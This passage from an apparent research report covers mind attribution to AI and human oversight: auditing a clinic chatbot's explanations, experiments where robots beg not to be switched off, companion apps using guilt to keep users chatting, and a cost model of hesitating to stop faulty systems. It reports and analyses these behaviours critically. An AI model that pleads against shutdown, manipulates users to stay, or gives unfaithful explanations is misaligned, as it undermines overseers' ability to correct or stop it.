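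### Checking an explanation against behaviour

An auditor can test a chatbot's explanation by changing the fact it cites and seeing whether the answer changes. In an invented example, a patient with poor kidney function asks a clinic's chatbot about Levaquin and mentions that a previous doctor prescribed a low dose. The chatbot recommends the lower of two doses. When the patient asks why, it says it chose that dose because of the patient's kidneys.

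1. The auditor writes down what the explanation predicts. If the kidneys produced the recommendation, the chatbot should recommend the lower dose less often to an otherwise identical patient with healthy kidneys.
2. The auditor looks for another possible cause that the explanation leaves out. Here it is the previous doctor's dose, since the chatbot may tend to go along with whatever the patient brings up.
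3. The auditor writes four versions of the question, with poor or healthy kidneys and with or without the previous dose, and changes nothing else.
4. The auditor runs each version 50 times, in a new conversation each time, because a chatbot's answers vary.

| Kidneys | Previous low dose mentioned | Lower dose recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Yes | 46 of 50 |
| Healthy | Yes | 44 of 50 |
| Poor | No | 12 of 50 |
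| Healthy | No | 9 of 50 |

Poor kidney function raises the share of lower doses by 4 percentage points when the patient mentions the previous dose and by 6 points otherwise. The average is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 15. Mentioning the previous dose raises the share by 68 or 70 points, depending on kidney function. The explanation is seriously incomplete because it omits this mention, the main influence on the answer. It may also be false, but the auditor would need more runs to rule out a small effect of kidney function.

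The audit needs the two versions that leave out the previous dose. When the patient mentions that dose, the chatbot recommends the lower dose almost every time, so the kidneys can make little difference. An auditor who ran only the top two rows could wrongly dismiss a reason that matters in other conversations.

Asking for an explanation in every run also helps. If the chatbot cites the patient's kidneys when they work poorly and "general caution" when they are healthy, but never the previous dose, it is probably giving whatever explanation sounds reasonable for each patient. This would resemble what Hao and colleagues found after they inserted reasoning.

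If the auditor can see and edit the model's reasoning, they can run further tests. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four standard ones: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake, rewording the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless filler. In this case the auditor could change "the patient's kidneys are weak" to "the patient's kidneys are healthy" in the reasoning and see whether the dose changes. If the dose stays the same, the sentence may have had no effect, or the model may have taken the correct information from the question, as with the 60 metres in the sprint problem. The auditor should therefore change the question and the reasoning both separately and together.

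Testing whether the explanation is faithful doesn't show whether the dose is right. In the invented results, the chatbot gives nearly the same recommendations to patients with poor and healthy kidneys, which would be dangerous if the correct doses differ. The auditor has to check the recommendations against the drug's label. A chatbot could also fail the label check but pass the faithfulness test by accurately reporting that it relied on a bad reason.

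The four questions test only one explanation of one recommendation. Kidney function might affect the chatbot's answer when the question is about another drug, or when the patient gives a test result instead of a description. Before the clinic shows explanations to patients, the auditor should repeat the test on a random sample of real questions and count how many of the stated reasons affect the answer.

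## Deciding to correct, switch off or retire a system

When an audit shows that a clinic's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, someone has to decide whether to correct it, restrict it or switch it off. Most experiments on such decisions involve robots, because researchers began asking people to switch off robots well before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation.

### Switching off a robot

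In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. The robot was their partner and gave either clever or poor suggestions about which colours to try. Its manner was either agreeable (it asked whether it could make a suggestion) or disagreeable (it insisted that it was its turn). Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, which would permanently erase its memory and personality.

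When the experimenter told participants over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, it responded with pleas to stay on, such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" All participants switched it off by turning a dial, and its speech slowed as they turned. The table gives their average hesitation in seconds, measured from the instruction until the dial reached "off".

| Robot's suggestions | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
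|---|---|---|
| Clever | 15.3 | 34.5 |
| Poor | 11.8 | 17.7 |

People took about three times as long to switch off the clever, agreeable robot as the less clever, disagreeable one. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so they spent nearly all of this time waiting. But the researchers had to exclude 11 of their 49 participants, mostly because of a software error. That left only 8 to 11 people in each group, and the researchers warn that the results should be interpreted with great care.

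Bartneck and colleagues interpret hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed alive. They don't report asking participants about this directly, and people might also have waited to hear what a clever robot would say next. The robot begged in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether begging made a difference.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, varied whether a robot begged to stay on. They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some participants the robot joked and talked about itself, and with the rest it only recorded their answers. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot either stayed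 silent or cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the other 42. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 13 to 42. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. Some gave more than one reason. Others said that they had a free choice, wanted to see whether it would go on interacting, or were afraid of doing something wrong. These last reasons don't require any belief that the robot has a mind.

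The friendlier conversation made people like the robot more but had no significant effect on whether they switched it off. Those who did switch it off hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds, when a previously impersonal robot objected. They hesitated for 6.2 seconds when a friendly robot objected and 4 to 5 seconds when either robot was silent. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the objection didn't fit people's impression of the impersonal robot as a machine, so they needed time to make sense of it. If so, hesitation can reflect surprise rather than sympathy, which makes it a poor measure of mind attribution.

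Nobody refused to erase iCat forever, yet 13 people refused to switch Nao off for a few minutes, most likely because iCat's players were instructed to do it and Nao's were given a choice. Horstmann and colleagues describe two earlier experiments consistent with this. In one, all the participants obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. In the other, a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, all of them gave a robot the strongest electric shock, even though they showed compassion for it. Someone whose job clearly requires stopping a faulty system may therefore stop it despite feeling bad about it.

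Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, studied how people react to an ordinary shutdown without pleading. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned over as if it were interested. The researcher then asked them to press the arm's power switch to prevent overheating, and the paper reports no refusals. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, as such robots normally do. For the other half, the arm first folded slowly inwards.

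In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 20 people who saw the arm collapse described it in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw it fold. Those who saw it fold mostly said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. They also rated the arm as more intelligent and more alive than the other group did. A gentle shutdown may make people more comfortable switching off a machine while also making it seem to have more of a mind. However, the word "dying" is weak evidence of mind attribution, since people also say their phone has died.

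| Experiment | What people heard | Left the robot on |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | An instruction, then begging | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | An option, then an objection | 13 of 43 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | An option, then silence | 1 of 42 |
| Oberlender and Erel | A request with a practical reason | None reported, of 40 |

### From robots to text chatbots

The clinic's manager would probably switch off a chatbot from a settings page, with no conversation open and nothing collapsing in front of her. She also has patients to protect, whereas Horstmann's students lost nothing by leaving Nao on. Both differences suggest she would hesitate less than they did. But she might hesitate more because a modern chatbot can respond to her particular doubts, while the robots had only scripted lines, and because she may have worked with it for months. The robot experiments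 show that a plea can change an optional decision, but we can't infer from them how often a manager would leave a faulty chatbot running.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people decide whether to switch off a text chatbot. The closest, *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), is about correcting one. In it, 244 people labelled 20 images with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was right about the first 12 and wrong about the last 8. It then apologised, blamed long hours, dust and poor cooling, and promised to do better.

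The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's name and picture, its use of emojis, and whether it expressed emotions such as sadness and self-blame. Expressing emotion most increased how much people thought the chatbot had a mind of its own, consciousness, desires and similar capacities, from an average of 2.70 to 4.14 out of 7. It also made people slightly more willing to help the chatbot when it had trouble, for example by correcting a wrong label (4.11 against 3.76 out of 5). The human name and the emojis raised ratings of the chatbot's mind less and had no significant effect on willingness to help.

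Sympathy for a chatbot could therefore lead people to correct it more, which is what a developer usually wants. But Li and colleagues measured willingness to correct the chatbot with a single question that described correction as help. They didn't ask whether people would rather replace the chatbot, and one that had been wrong eight times in a row might well need replacing. A manager who feels sorry for the clinic's chatbot might spend weeks improving its instructions when she should have taken it offline on the first day.

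### More protective or more wary

Attributing a mind to a system can also make people afraid of it. Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments in which 2,702 US adults read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. The descriptions differed in whether Corion was autonomous (it set its own goals and could turn itself on) and whether it was sentient (it had sensations, moods and emotions). Participants then answered questions about whether AI in general deserves respect and fair treatment, whether it may harm people, and whether they would support bans on developing advanced AI.

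| Experiment | Corion's description | Moral consideration | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomous | Higher | Higher | No effect |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentient | Higher on one of two measures | Higher | Higher |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomous | Higher on one of two measures | Higher | No effect |
| 3 (741 people) | Sentient | Higher | No effect | Lower |
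| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomous | Higher | Higher | No effect |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Sentient | Higher | No effect | No effect |

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raises moral consideration more than autonomy does, and that autonomy raises perceived threat more than sentience does. The conclusion about threat has more support, because autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, although the effects were small. The evidence on moral consideration is less consistent. In the third experiment, sentience explained about 4% of the variation in views on how people should treat AI and autonomy about 1%, but in the fourth and largest, each explained about 2%.

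Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and had no effect in the last. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT's release, or the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience", might explain the differences. The questions were about whether to develop future systems, so the answers can't show whether a manager would stop one that is already running.

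The extra fear of an autonomous Corion may not be a distortion either. In the description, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then dropped its maths work to read about wind. An assistant that does this is harder to control, whether or not it has a mind. To isolate the effect of mind attribution, researchers would need to describe the same behaviour in both mental and non-mental language.

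Many people also expect a conscious AI to be more dangerous. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed, compared with 46% and 25% of the researchers. Yet both groups leaned towards giving such systems some moral protections, such as respect and legal protection. A manager who thinks a chatbot is conscious could therefore want both to protect it and to watch it more closely.

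### Blaming the chatbot

Pauketat and colleagues cite research showing that mind perception affects how much responsibility and blame people assign to AI. This fits the link between agency and punishment that Gray and colleagues found in 2007. When asked to imagine AI systems that definitely had subjective experience, Dreksler's respondents strongly agreed that such systems should be accountable for their actions.

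Blaming a chatbot could make an oversight judgment harsher or more lenient. A manager who thinks the chatbot should have known better may want to get rid of it. But if she thinks of it as a colleague, she may also accept an excuse, such as the dust and long hours Li's chatbot complained about, or take its apology as a sign that it has learned. That would usually be a mistake, because an apology in one conversation doesn't change the underlying model. The next patient may get the same wrong dose unless someone changes the model, its instructions or the information it receives.

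Blaming the chatbot may also draw attention away from the people who built and approved it. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, warn that companies could deliberately make systems appear conscious to avoid liability, though they offer this as a scenario and have no data on how likely it is. In the clinic, it would be sensible for the incident report to name the person responsible for each part of the system, whatever else it records about the chatbot's behaviour.

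### Attachment to a chatbot

People may also want to keep a chatbot running because they would miss it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the much smaller decision to leave a conversation. They tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as appealing to the user's guilt about leaving or hinting at something it had not yet said.

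In experiments with 3,300 US adults, they found that these tactics increased people's activity in the chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger at the pressure, rather than enjoyment. Neither motive requires a belief that the chatbot would suffer if they left. In the final experiment, the tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A chatbot that begs a manager not to switch it off might therefore delay her briefly and then make her more determined to do it.

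The strongest public resistance to removing a chatbot was over GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite further protests. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

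Some of the users who protested surely saw a mind in GPT-4o, but others may have protested because they liked its writing style or relied on it for company. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of the companion app Replika reported something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play, even though the app kept running. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that attachment and belief in AI consciousness don't always rise together.

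Two questions would help to separate protesters' worry about harm to GPT-4o from their wish to keep its company. First, would they be satisfied if OpenAI kept the model running but never let anyone talk to it? That might reassure someone who thinks retirement harms the model, but not someone who misses it. Second, would they accept an exact imitation? Someone who misses the model's company might, while someone worried about the original probably wouldn't.

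Users' attachment to a model still matters to an oversight decision, because losing a companion suddenly can hurt people. A developer can reduce that harm by giving notice or helping users move to another model. But the number of people who protest isn't evidence of whether the model is safe, so it shouldn't affect the estimate of how often the model makes mistakes.

### What hesitation costs

A simple model shows how reluctance to stop a system can lead to more missed faults. Suppose the clinic's manager combines all her evidence of a fault, such as complaints and failed test questions, into one number, x. This number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for sound systems and 2 for faulty ones. She switches a system off whenever x is above her threshold.

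With a threshold of 1, she stops 84% of faulty systems and 16% of sound ones. If she becomes reluctant and raises the threshold to 1.5, she stops 69% of faulty systems and 7% of sound ones. If she becomes wary and lowers it to 0.5, she stops 93% of faulty systems and 31% of sound ones.

To compare the thresholds, suppose also that 100 of every 1,000 systems she reviews are faulty and that missing a fault is nine times as bad as stopping a sound system. The last column counts each needless stop as 1 and each missed fault as 9.

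| Threshold | Faults missed | Sound systems stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (wary) | 7 | 278 | 338 |
| 1 | 16 | 143 | 286 |
| 1.5 (reluctant) | 31 | 60 | 338 |

When missing a fault is this much worse than a needless stop, the best threshold is 1, and moving it half a point either way raises the total harm by about 18%. The best threshold changes with that ratio. If missing a fault were only three times as bad as a needless stop, for instance, the reluctant manager would do better than the one with a threshold of 1.

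In the same model, an auditor can't identify the cause of a manager's reluctance from stopping decisions alone. The manager might judge the evidence correctly but demand more of it before she acts. Or she might keep her threshold at 1 but find excuses for the chatbot, and so see every piece of evidence as half a point weaker than it is. Both would produce the same rates of missed faults and needless stops. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to ask the manager for her estimate of the error rate as well as her decision. If the clinic has also fixed its threshold in advance, any later change is easier to see.

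Hesitation can also simply delay the decision, as in the robot experiments. The gap between the fastest and slowest groups in the iCat experiment was 23 seconds, which would hardly matter for a chatbot that answers one patient a minute. But if the manager waits a week to see whether the chatbot improves, and it answers 500 questions a day with a wrong dose in 1% of them, 35 patients will get a wrong dose that week.

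### The dispute over AI welfare and control

Some researchers and executives think AI systems that appear conscious will be harder to control. Dreksler and colleagues report that in 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". The same year, Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino argued in *Science* that people who see AI systems as conscious may want to give them rights, including something like a right to survive, which would conflict with being able to shut them down.

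Zhou and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency in which a system that controls critical infrastructure malfunctions, a social media campaign calls shutting it down a violation of its rights, and the operators delay while people come to harm. They propose presuming that AI systems aren't conscious unless someone shows otherwise, and putting human welfare first while the question is open. Their argument is reasonable as a warning, but they don't provide evidence that operators would delay. The robot experiments only partly support it, since participants who were given an instruction obeyed it even when the robot begged.

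Other researchers think some concern for AI systems may be justified. According to Dreksler and colleagues, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others argue that a realistic possibility that a system has subjective experiences is enough reason to consider its welfare and take precautions. They can argue this without claiming that current chatbots are conscious. Similarly, someone who isn't sure whether a crab feels pain can still choose a quicker way to kill it.

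Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, discuss mistakes in both directions. If people wrongly attribute consciousness to AI, they may divert resources from humans and animals. If they also give AI systems political rights, they may forbid intrusive monitoring or deceptive tests, making those systems harder to keep safe. Chandaria and colleagues cite Long and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel among those who discuss this problem, so people can care about AI welfare and still acknowledge the risk to human control. If people wrongly deny consciousness, they may delete or retrain beings that can suffer, possibly in enormous numbers, since developers can copy software cheaply.

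The dispute is hard to settle because the estimates depend heavily on theory. Chandaria and colleagues built a model that combines evidence about an AI system with a person's confidence in different theories of consciousness. For current language models, it gave probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this spread shows how sensitive the model is to those assumptions and isn't a measured range for the real probability. Among Dreksler's respondents, the median estimate of the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience in 2024 was 1% for AI researchers and 5% for the public.

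The two sides disagree less about the clinic than about future systems with legal rights. Neither position implies that a manager should leave a chatbot running while it gives patients the wrong dose, but they differ over whether her reluctance to switch it off should count at all when the evidence of a fault is uncertain.

### When is hesitation a bias?

Reluctance to switch off a chatbot could be reasonable if doing so might wrong it. In the threshold model, let W be the expected moral harm of switching off any system, sound or faulty, on the scale where needlessly stopping a sound one is still a loss of 1. Stopping a sound system then has a total loss of 1 + W, and stopping a faulty one has a net benefit of 9 − W.

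The best threshold is the value of x at which these costs and savings balance. Evidence of strength x is e^(2x − 2) times as likely to come from a faulty system as from a sound one, and sound systems are nine times as common, so the manager should be indifferent when

e^(2x − 2) × (9 − W) = 9 × (1 + W).

If W is 0, the solution is x = 1, the original threshold, and it rises to 1.5 when W is about 1.3. The reluctant manager's threshold is therefore correct if the expected moral harm of switching a chatbot off is slightly worse than a needless interruption to the clinic's service. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that switching it off harms the chatbot, that harm would have to be about 130 times as bad as such an interruption. She could believe this about permanently destroying a conscious being, but much less easily about a pause.

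This argument can justify a higher threshold. But even if every concern about the chatbot's welfare were correct, the manager would still be wrong to lower her estimate of its error rate because it seems sorry.

Her reluctance also needs to depend on something relevant to welfare. In the robot experiments, people responded to behavior the researchers had scripted. Nao's fear of being switched off was a line of dialogue, and the robot that stayed silent was the same model. Students in Oberlender and Erel's study described a robotic arm as dying or going to sleep depending on how its motors stopped. If any of these machines had an interest in staying on, the silent ones presumably had the same interest. Concern that depends on a plea would protect the systems that express distress most effectively and overlook any that suffer without expressing it.

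Researchers could test for this by building two chatbots on the same model, with the same error record, and instructing only one to express regret and a wish to continue. They would randomly assign each manager to review one chatbot, estimate its error rate, decide whether to switch it off, and rate how bad being switched off would be for it. If the estimated error rates differ, the expressions of regret have biased the managers' view of the evidence. If only the decisions differ, the managers are treating the chatbot's manner as a reason to protect it. This is hard to defend when they know the manner comes from a one-line instruction, although someone who thinks acting out distress could involve real distress might disagree.

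Participants in the iCat experiment believed they were erasing it forever, whereas a clinic can usually switch off its chatbot without deleting anything. Retiring a model from a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is also different from destroying the files needed to run it again. A manager worried about the chatbot's welfare can therefore take it offline as soon as she suspects a fault, keep a copy, and decide about deletion later.

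## Designing the rating and oversight task

If a clinic can switch off its chatbot without deleting it, staff have one less reason to hesitate before doing so. A programme can build in other safeguards before anyone rates a reply or reviews a fault, but few have much evidence behind them. Freire and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing anthropomorphism through design, communication, education and regulation, and concluded that researchers still need to test them in the settings where people would use them.

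The table lists the main safeguards in the order a programme would apply them. "Tested" means researchers tried the safeguard and measured both how much of a mind people attributed to the system and how they judged its output. "Related" means they tested something similar, such as tone or politeness. "Reasoned" means there is an argument for the safeguard but apparently no experiment.

| Stage | Safeguard | Evidence |
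|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Describe the system as a machine | Tested, little effect |
| Replies | Rewrite them neutrally before rating | Reasoned |
| Replies | Train the chatbot to sound less human | Related |
| Rating | Score accuracy and manner separately | Reasoned |
| Rating | Give raters written criteria, including rules on claims of feeling | Reasoned |
| Rating | Collect ratings away from the chatbot | Related, replication failed |
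| Rating | Choose between first-party and third-party raters | Related |
| Oversight | Fix stopping criteria in advance | Reasoned |
| Oversight | Add a decision-maker who doesn't see the conversation | Reasoned |

### Briefing the raters

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos about language models. The machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video covered what they are good for, and the companion video presented them as potential social partners with intentions. All three videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

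In the first experiment, the 470 people described earlier rated language models on 40 capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7. Those who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 5.00 for cognitive capacities, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and 2.15 for emotional capacities, compared with 1.62. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned.

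The machine video didn't lower these ratings below those of people who saw no video. Emotional ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, but cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. A briefing therefore seems more likely to raise mind attribution than to reduce it, and avoiding onboarding material that presents the chatbot as a friend is probably more important than adding a lecture on how it works. The machine video also left people feeling more positive about language models than those who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48).

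Nine months later, the researchers showed the same videos to 604 new people and gave them eight hard factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer and explanation from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the explanations were self-contradictory. One included the claims that people can scuba dive at a sunken city and that diving there is completely banned.

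People who watched the companion video again attributed more mental capacities to Theta, but they didn't rely on it more. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 74 to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. Those who watched the machine video relied less on Theta when it contradicted itself. They agreed with 57% of its inconsistent answers, compared with an average of 62% across all four groups, and were no less willing to accept consistent answers.

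This result is useful for briefing raters, but it isn't evidence that the video corrected a distortion caused by mind attribution. The machine video didn't reduce how much mind people saw in language models, so it probably worked in some other way, perhaps by making people look harder for mistakes. Theta's inconsistent answers were right half the time, so rejecting more of them doesn't by itself make people more accurate. A programme could instead tell raters to check whether a reply contradicts itself, though nobody seems to have compared that instruction with a video.

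The effect of a briefing may also fade once the work starts. Among people who saw the companion video, those who had already worked through Theta's answers rated its cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't yet. The difference only just reached significance.

Two other experiments found that changing the wording of a text had very little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 US adults read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version with human-like language, for example that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The other half read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether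 humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. Another 97 people who read articles warning about the dangers of AI reported clearly worse views of its effect on society and of safety testing, so the questions could detect a change in opinion. In the study that compared ChatGPT with infants and animals, Stone also gave participants a news story with either anthropomorphic or computational metaphors. The choice of metaphor had no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to language models.

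The choice of questions can't fully explain why Chen and colleagues found an effect and the others didn't. Hou and colleagues could have missed a change in mind attribution because they didn't ask about mental capacities, but Stone did ask about them. A better explanation is that the companion video included a claim about what language models are, while the other two experiments mostly changed the words. The strong reaction to the articles about danger also suggests that people respond more to a text's claims than to its vocabulary.

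The results may also have simpler explanations. Chen's participants rated mental capacities right after a video that presented language models as companions, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Stone's abstract gives no effect sizes, so a small effect is still possible. An experiment that varied the claim and the wording separately would help settle this. Until then, a programme should check what its onboarding material claims about the system, but it doesn't need to remove every "the model thinks" from its guidelines.

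### Changing the replies

A programme can also remove mind cues from replies before raters see them. If raters only need to check facts, a language model can delete greetings, apologies and expressions of emotion, and the programme can then apply the accuracy score to the original reply. This should prevent a warm manner from influencing the score, but nobody appears to have tested it on mind attribution. As with the rewritten pairs described earlier, someone needs to check that the facts haven't changed. The method doesn't work when raters are judging manner, because it removes the wording they need to see.

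DumT, the method that Cheng and colleagues used to make Llama 3 sound less human, changes the chatbot itself. Its procedure has three steps:

1. Combine the preference pairs from PRISM, UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, remove duplicates and unsafe material, and set aside 10% for testing.
2. From the rest, randomly choose 500 pairs in which the preferred reply has a lower HumT score than the rejected one.
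3. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

DPO treats the change in a reply's probability as its reward:

reward = τ × log (new probability / original probability),

where τ is the same penalty strength as before. Training adjusts the model so that, when these rewards go into the Bradley-Terry formula, the preferred replies are as likely as possible to win. For example, suppose that τ = 0.1 and that training has doubled the probability of a plain reply and halved that of a chatty one. The plain reply's reward is then 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14 higher, and the formula gives it a 53% chance of winning. If the data contain many pairs like this in which the plain reply won, training will push the two probabilities further apart.

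Training took three hours on one graphics processor. On the 3,565 test prompts, the new model had a lower average HumT score than both the original and a comparison model trained on 500 random preference pairs. On RewardBench, it did better than the original on difficult chat, reasoning and safety questions but worse on ordinary chat. Its overall score was similar to the comparison model's, so the improvement over the original probably came from preference training in general, not from the change in tone. The lower chat score may partly reflect the benchmark's bias towards human-sounding chat replies.

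When people compared the two versions, the less human one did best on prompts from PRISM, many of which concern contested values. It won 44% of those comparisons, and the original won 35%. On UltraFeedback prompts, the less human version won 38% and the original won 37%.

Cheng and colleagues showed that DumT can change a chatbot's tone with only 500 preferred replies, but they didn't measure whether readers saw less mind in the chatbot. Those replies were also often better in other ways, so the model may have learned more than a change of tone. The researchers acknowledge research showing that people favour more empathetic language when they want emotional support. A clinic could reasonably use such a method for questions about doses, but before using it with frightened patients, it should first find out which parts of a warm reply are helpful, while the chatbot still produces warm replies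 for raters to judge.

### Scoring accuracy and manner separately

When raters give a single overall score, a pleasant manner can make up for an error such as a wrong dose. Separate scores for manner and accuracy make this visible, but manner can still influence the accuracy score. In the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, a voice raised accuracy ratings even though the answers were identical. It therefore makes sense to have raters score accuracy first, from a neutral version of the reply, and to lock that score before they see the original.

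A chatbot's manner also needs more than one score. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces an eight-item questionnaire for conversations that have no correct answer, such as those about personal problems. Its items fall into three groups. The table shows how each group's score correlated with how empathic and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, in samples of 291 and 295 people.

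| Group of items | Example | Correlation with empathy | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint | 0.34 and 0.34 | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | 0.09 and −0.06 | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.24 and 0.25 |

A developer that penalises replies for their total score on this scale will also tend to penalise those that seem empathic, because the total correlates with empathy too (0.32 and 0.24). Penalising only obsequiousness would avoid most of this. Uncritical agreement is harder to deal with because readers find it empathic even though it can leave a user with a false belief. Raters could instead note whether the reply should have questioned something the user wrote, and whether it did. They could then mark down a reply for missing a mistake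 without also marking it down for seeming empathic.

Some of the items, such as whether a chatbot "appeared eager to please", encourage raters to think about its motives, which is a drawback in a study of mind attribution. An item about excessive flattery concerns only the text. A programme could choose items like this, or ask the others last. It could also use a language model for a first pass, since three models that Rehani and colleagues tested clearly distinguished sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. But the models rated the difference as larger than people did, so the programme shouldn't treat their scores as interchangeable with human ones.

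The scale shows that people can tell these aspects of manner apart, but nobody has yet demonstrated that asking about them separately reduces the effect of mind attribution on raters' overall preferences.

### Rules on claims of feeling

Raters who judge a reply's manner need to know whether a sentence such as "I'm so sorry" should count against it. A programme can borrow from the rules developers have published about what their chatbots should write. DeepMind's strict rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, forbade it to claim feelings or a human life history.

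OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, takes a more complex approach. In one example, a user feels a bit sad and asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant says cosmic rays have been flipping its bits and getting it down, because this is "pretending to have feelings". It also rejects a flat statement that the assistant is a language model without feelings, as "not natural or empathetic". In the approved reply, the assistant says it is "chugging along as always" and turns the conversation back to the user.

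In the other examples, the assistant may express ordinary sympathy but not attachment. When a user is grieving for a parent, the assistant begins the approved reply by saying how sorry it is. When a user is lonely, the assistant may offer to talk, but it shouldn't say that it wishes it could hold the user or that their conversations make it happy. In conversations about mental health, OpenAI wants the assistant to acknowledge the user's feelings without pretending to know what they are going through.

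Raters can distinguish replies that recognise the user's feelings, such as "That sounds exhausting", from replies that report the chatbot's own, such as "I've been worrying about you". "I'm so sorry" is harder to classify, since most people use it as a polite formula, but a participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues objected to this kind of apology. Written criteria should include borderline examples like this, or raters will classify them differently.

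The rules on consciousness are less settled. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, OpenAI wants its models to explain that the question is complex, but in practice they often just answer no. A programme that adopts this policy should tell raters not to reward a confident yes or no.

Raters also shouldn't assume that a chatbot follows the published rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, but also as partly a target that models don't yet follow perfectly. There is also no evidence that giving raters such rules makes them less likely to attribute minds to chatbots. A chatbot that never mentions feelings can still seem to have a mind because it reasons well.

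### Where people rate, and who rates

Collecting ratings on a separate page takes almost no effort, although the main evidence that people are polite to a computer when they rate it failed to replicate.

Choosing between first-party and third-party raters has larger consequences. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared the two on 1,920 conversations with four social chatbots. Participants acted out an emotional situation over six turns, then rated the conversation as a whole and chatbot qualities such as empathy, politeness and likability. Outsiders later read and rated the same conversations, with three outsiders for each rating task.

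The outsiders hardly agreed with each other. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, they scored from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. Their ratings of individual conversations correlated at only 0.32 with the participants' own ratings, while GPT-4, which received detailed instructions, reached 0.58. The outsiders also missed the difference between happy and sad situations that appeared in the participants' ratings.

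Some of this is just noise. If an alpha of 0.11 is roughly the reliability of one outsider, the average of three has a reliability of about

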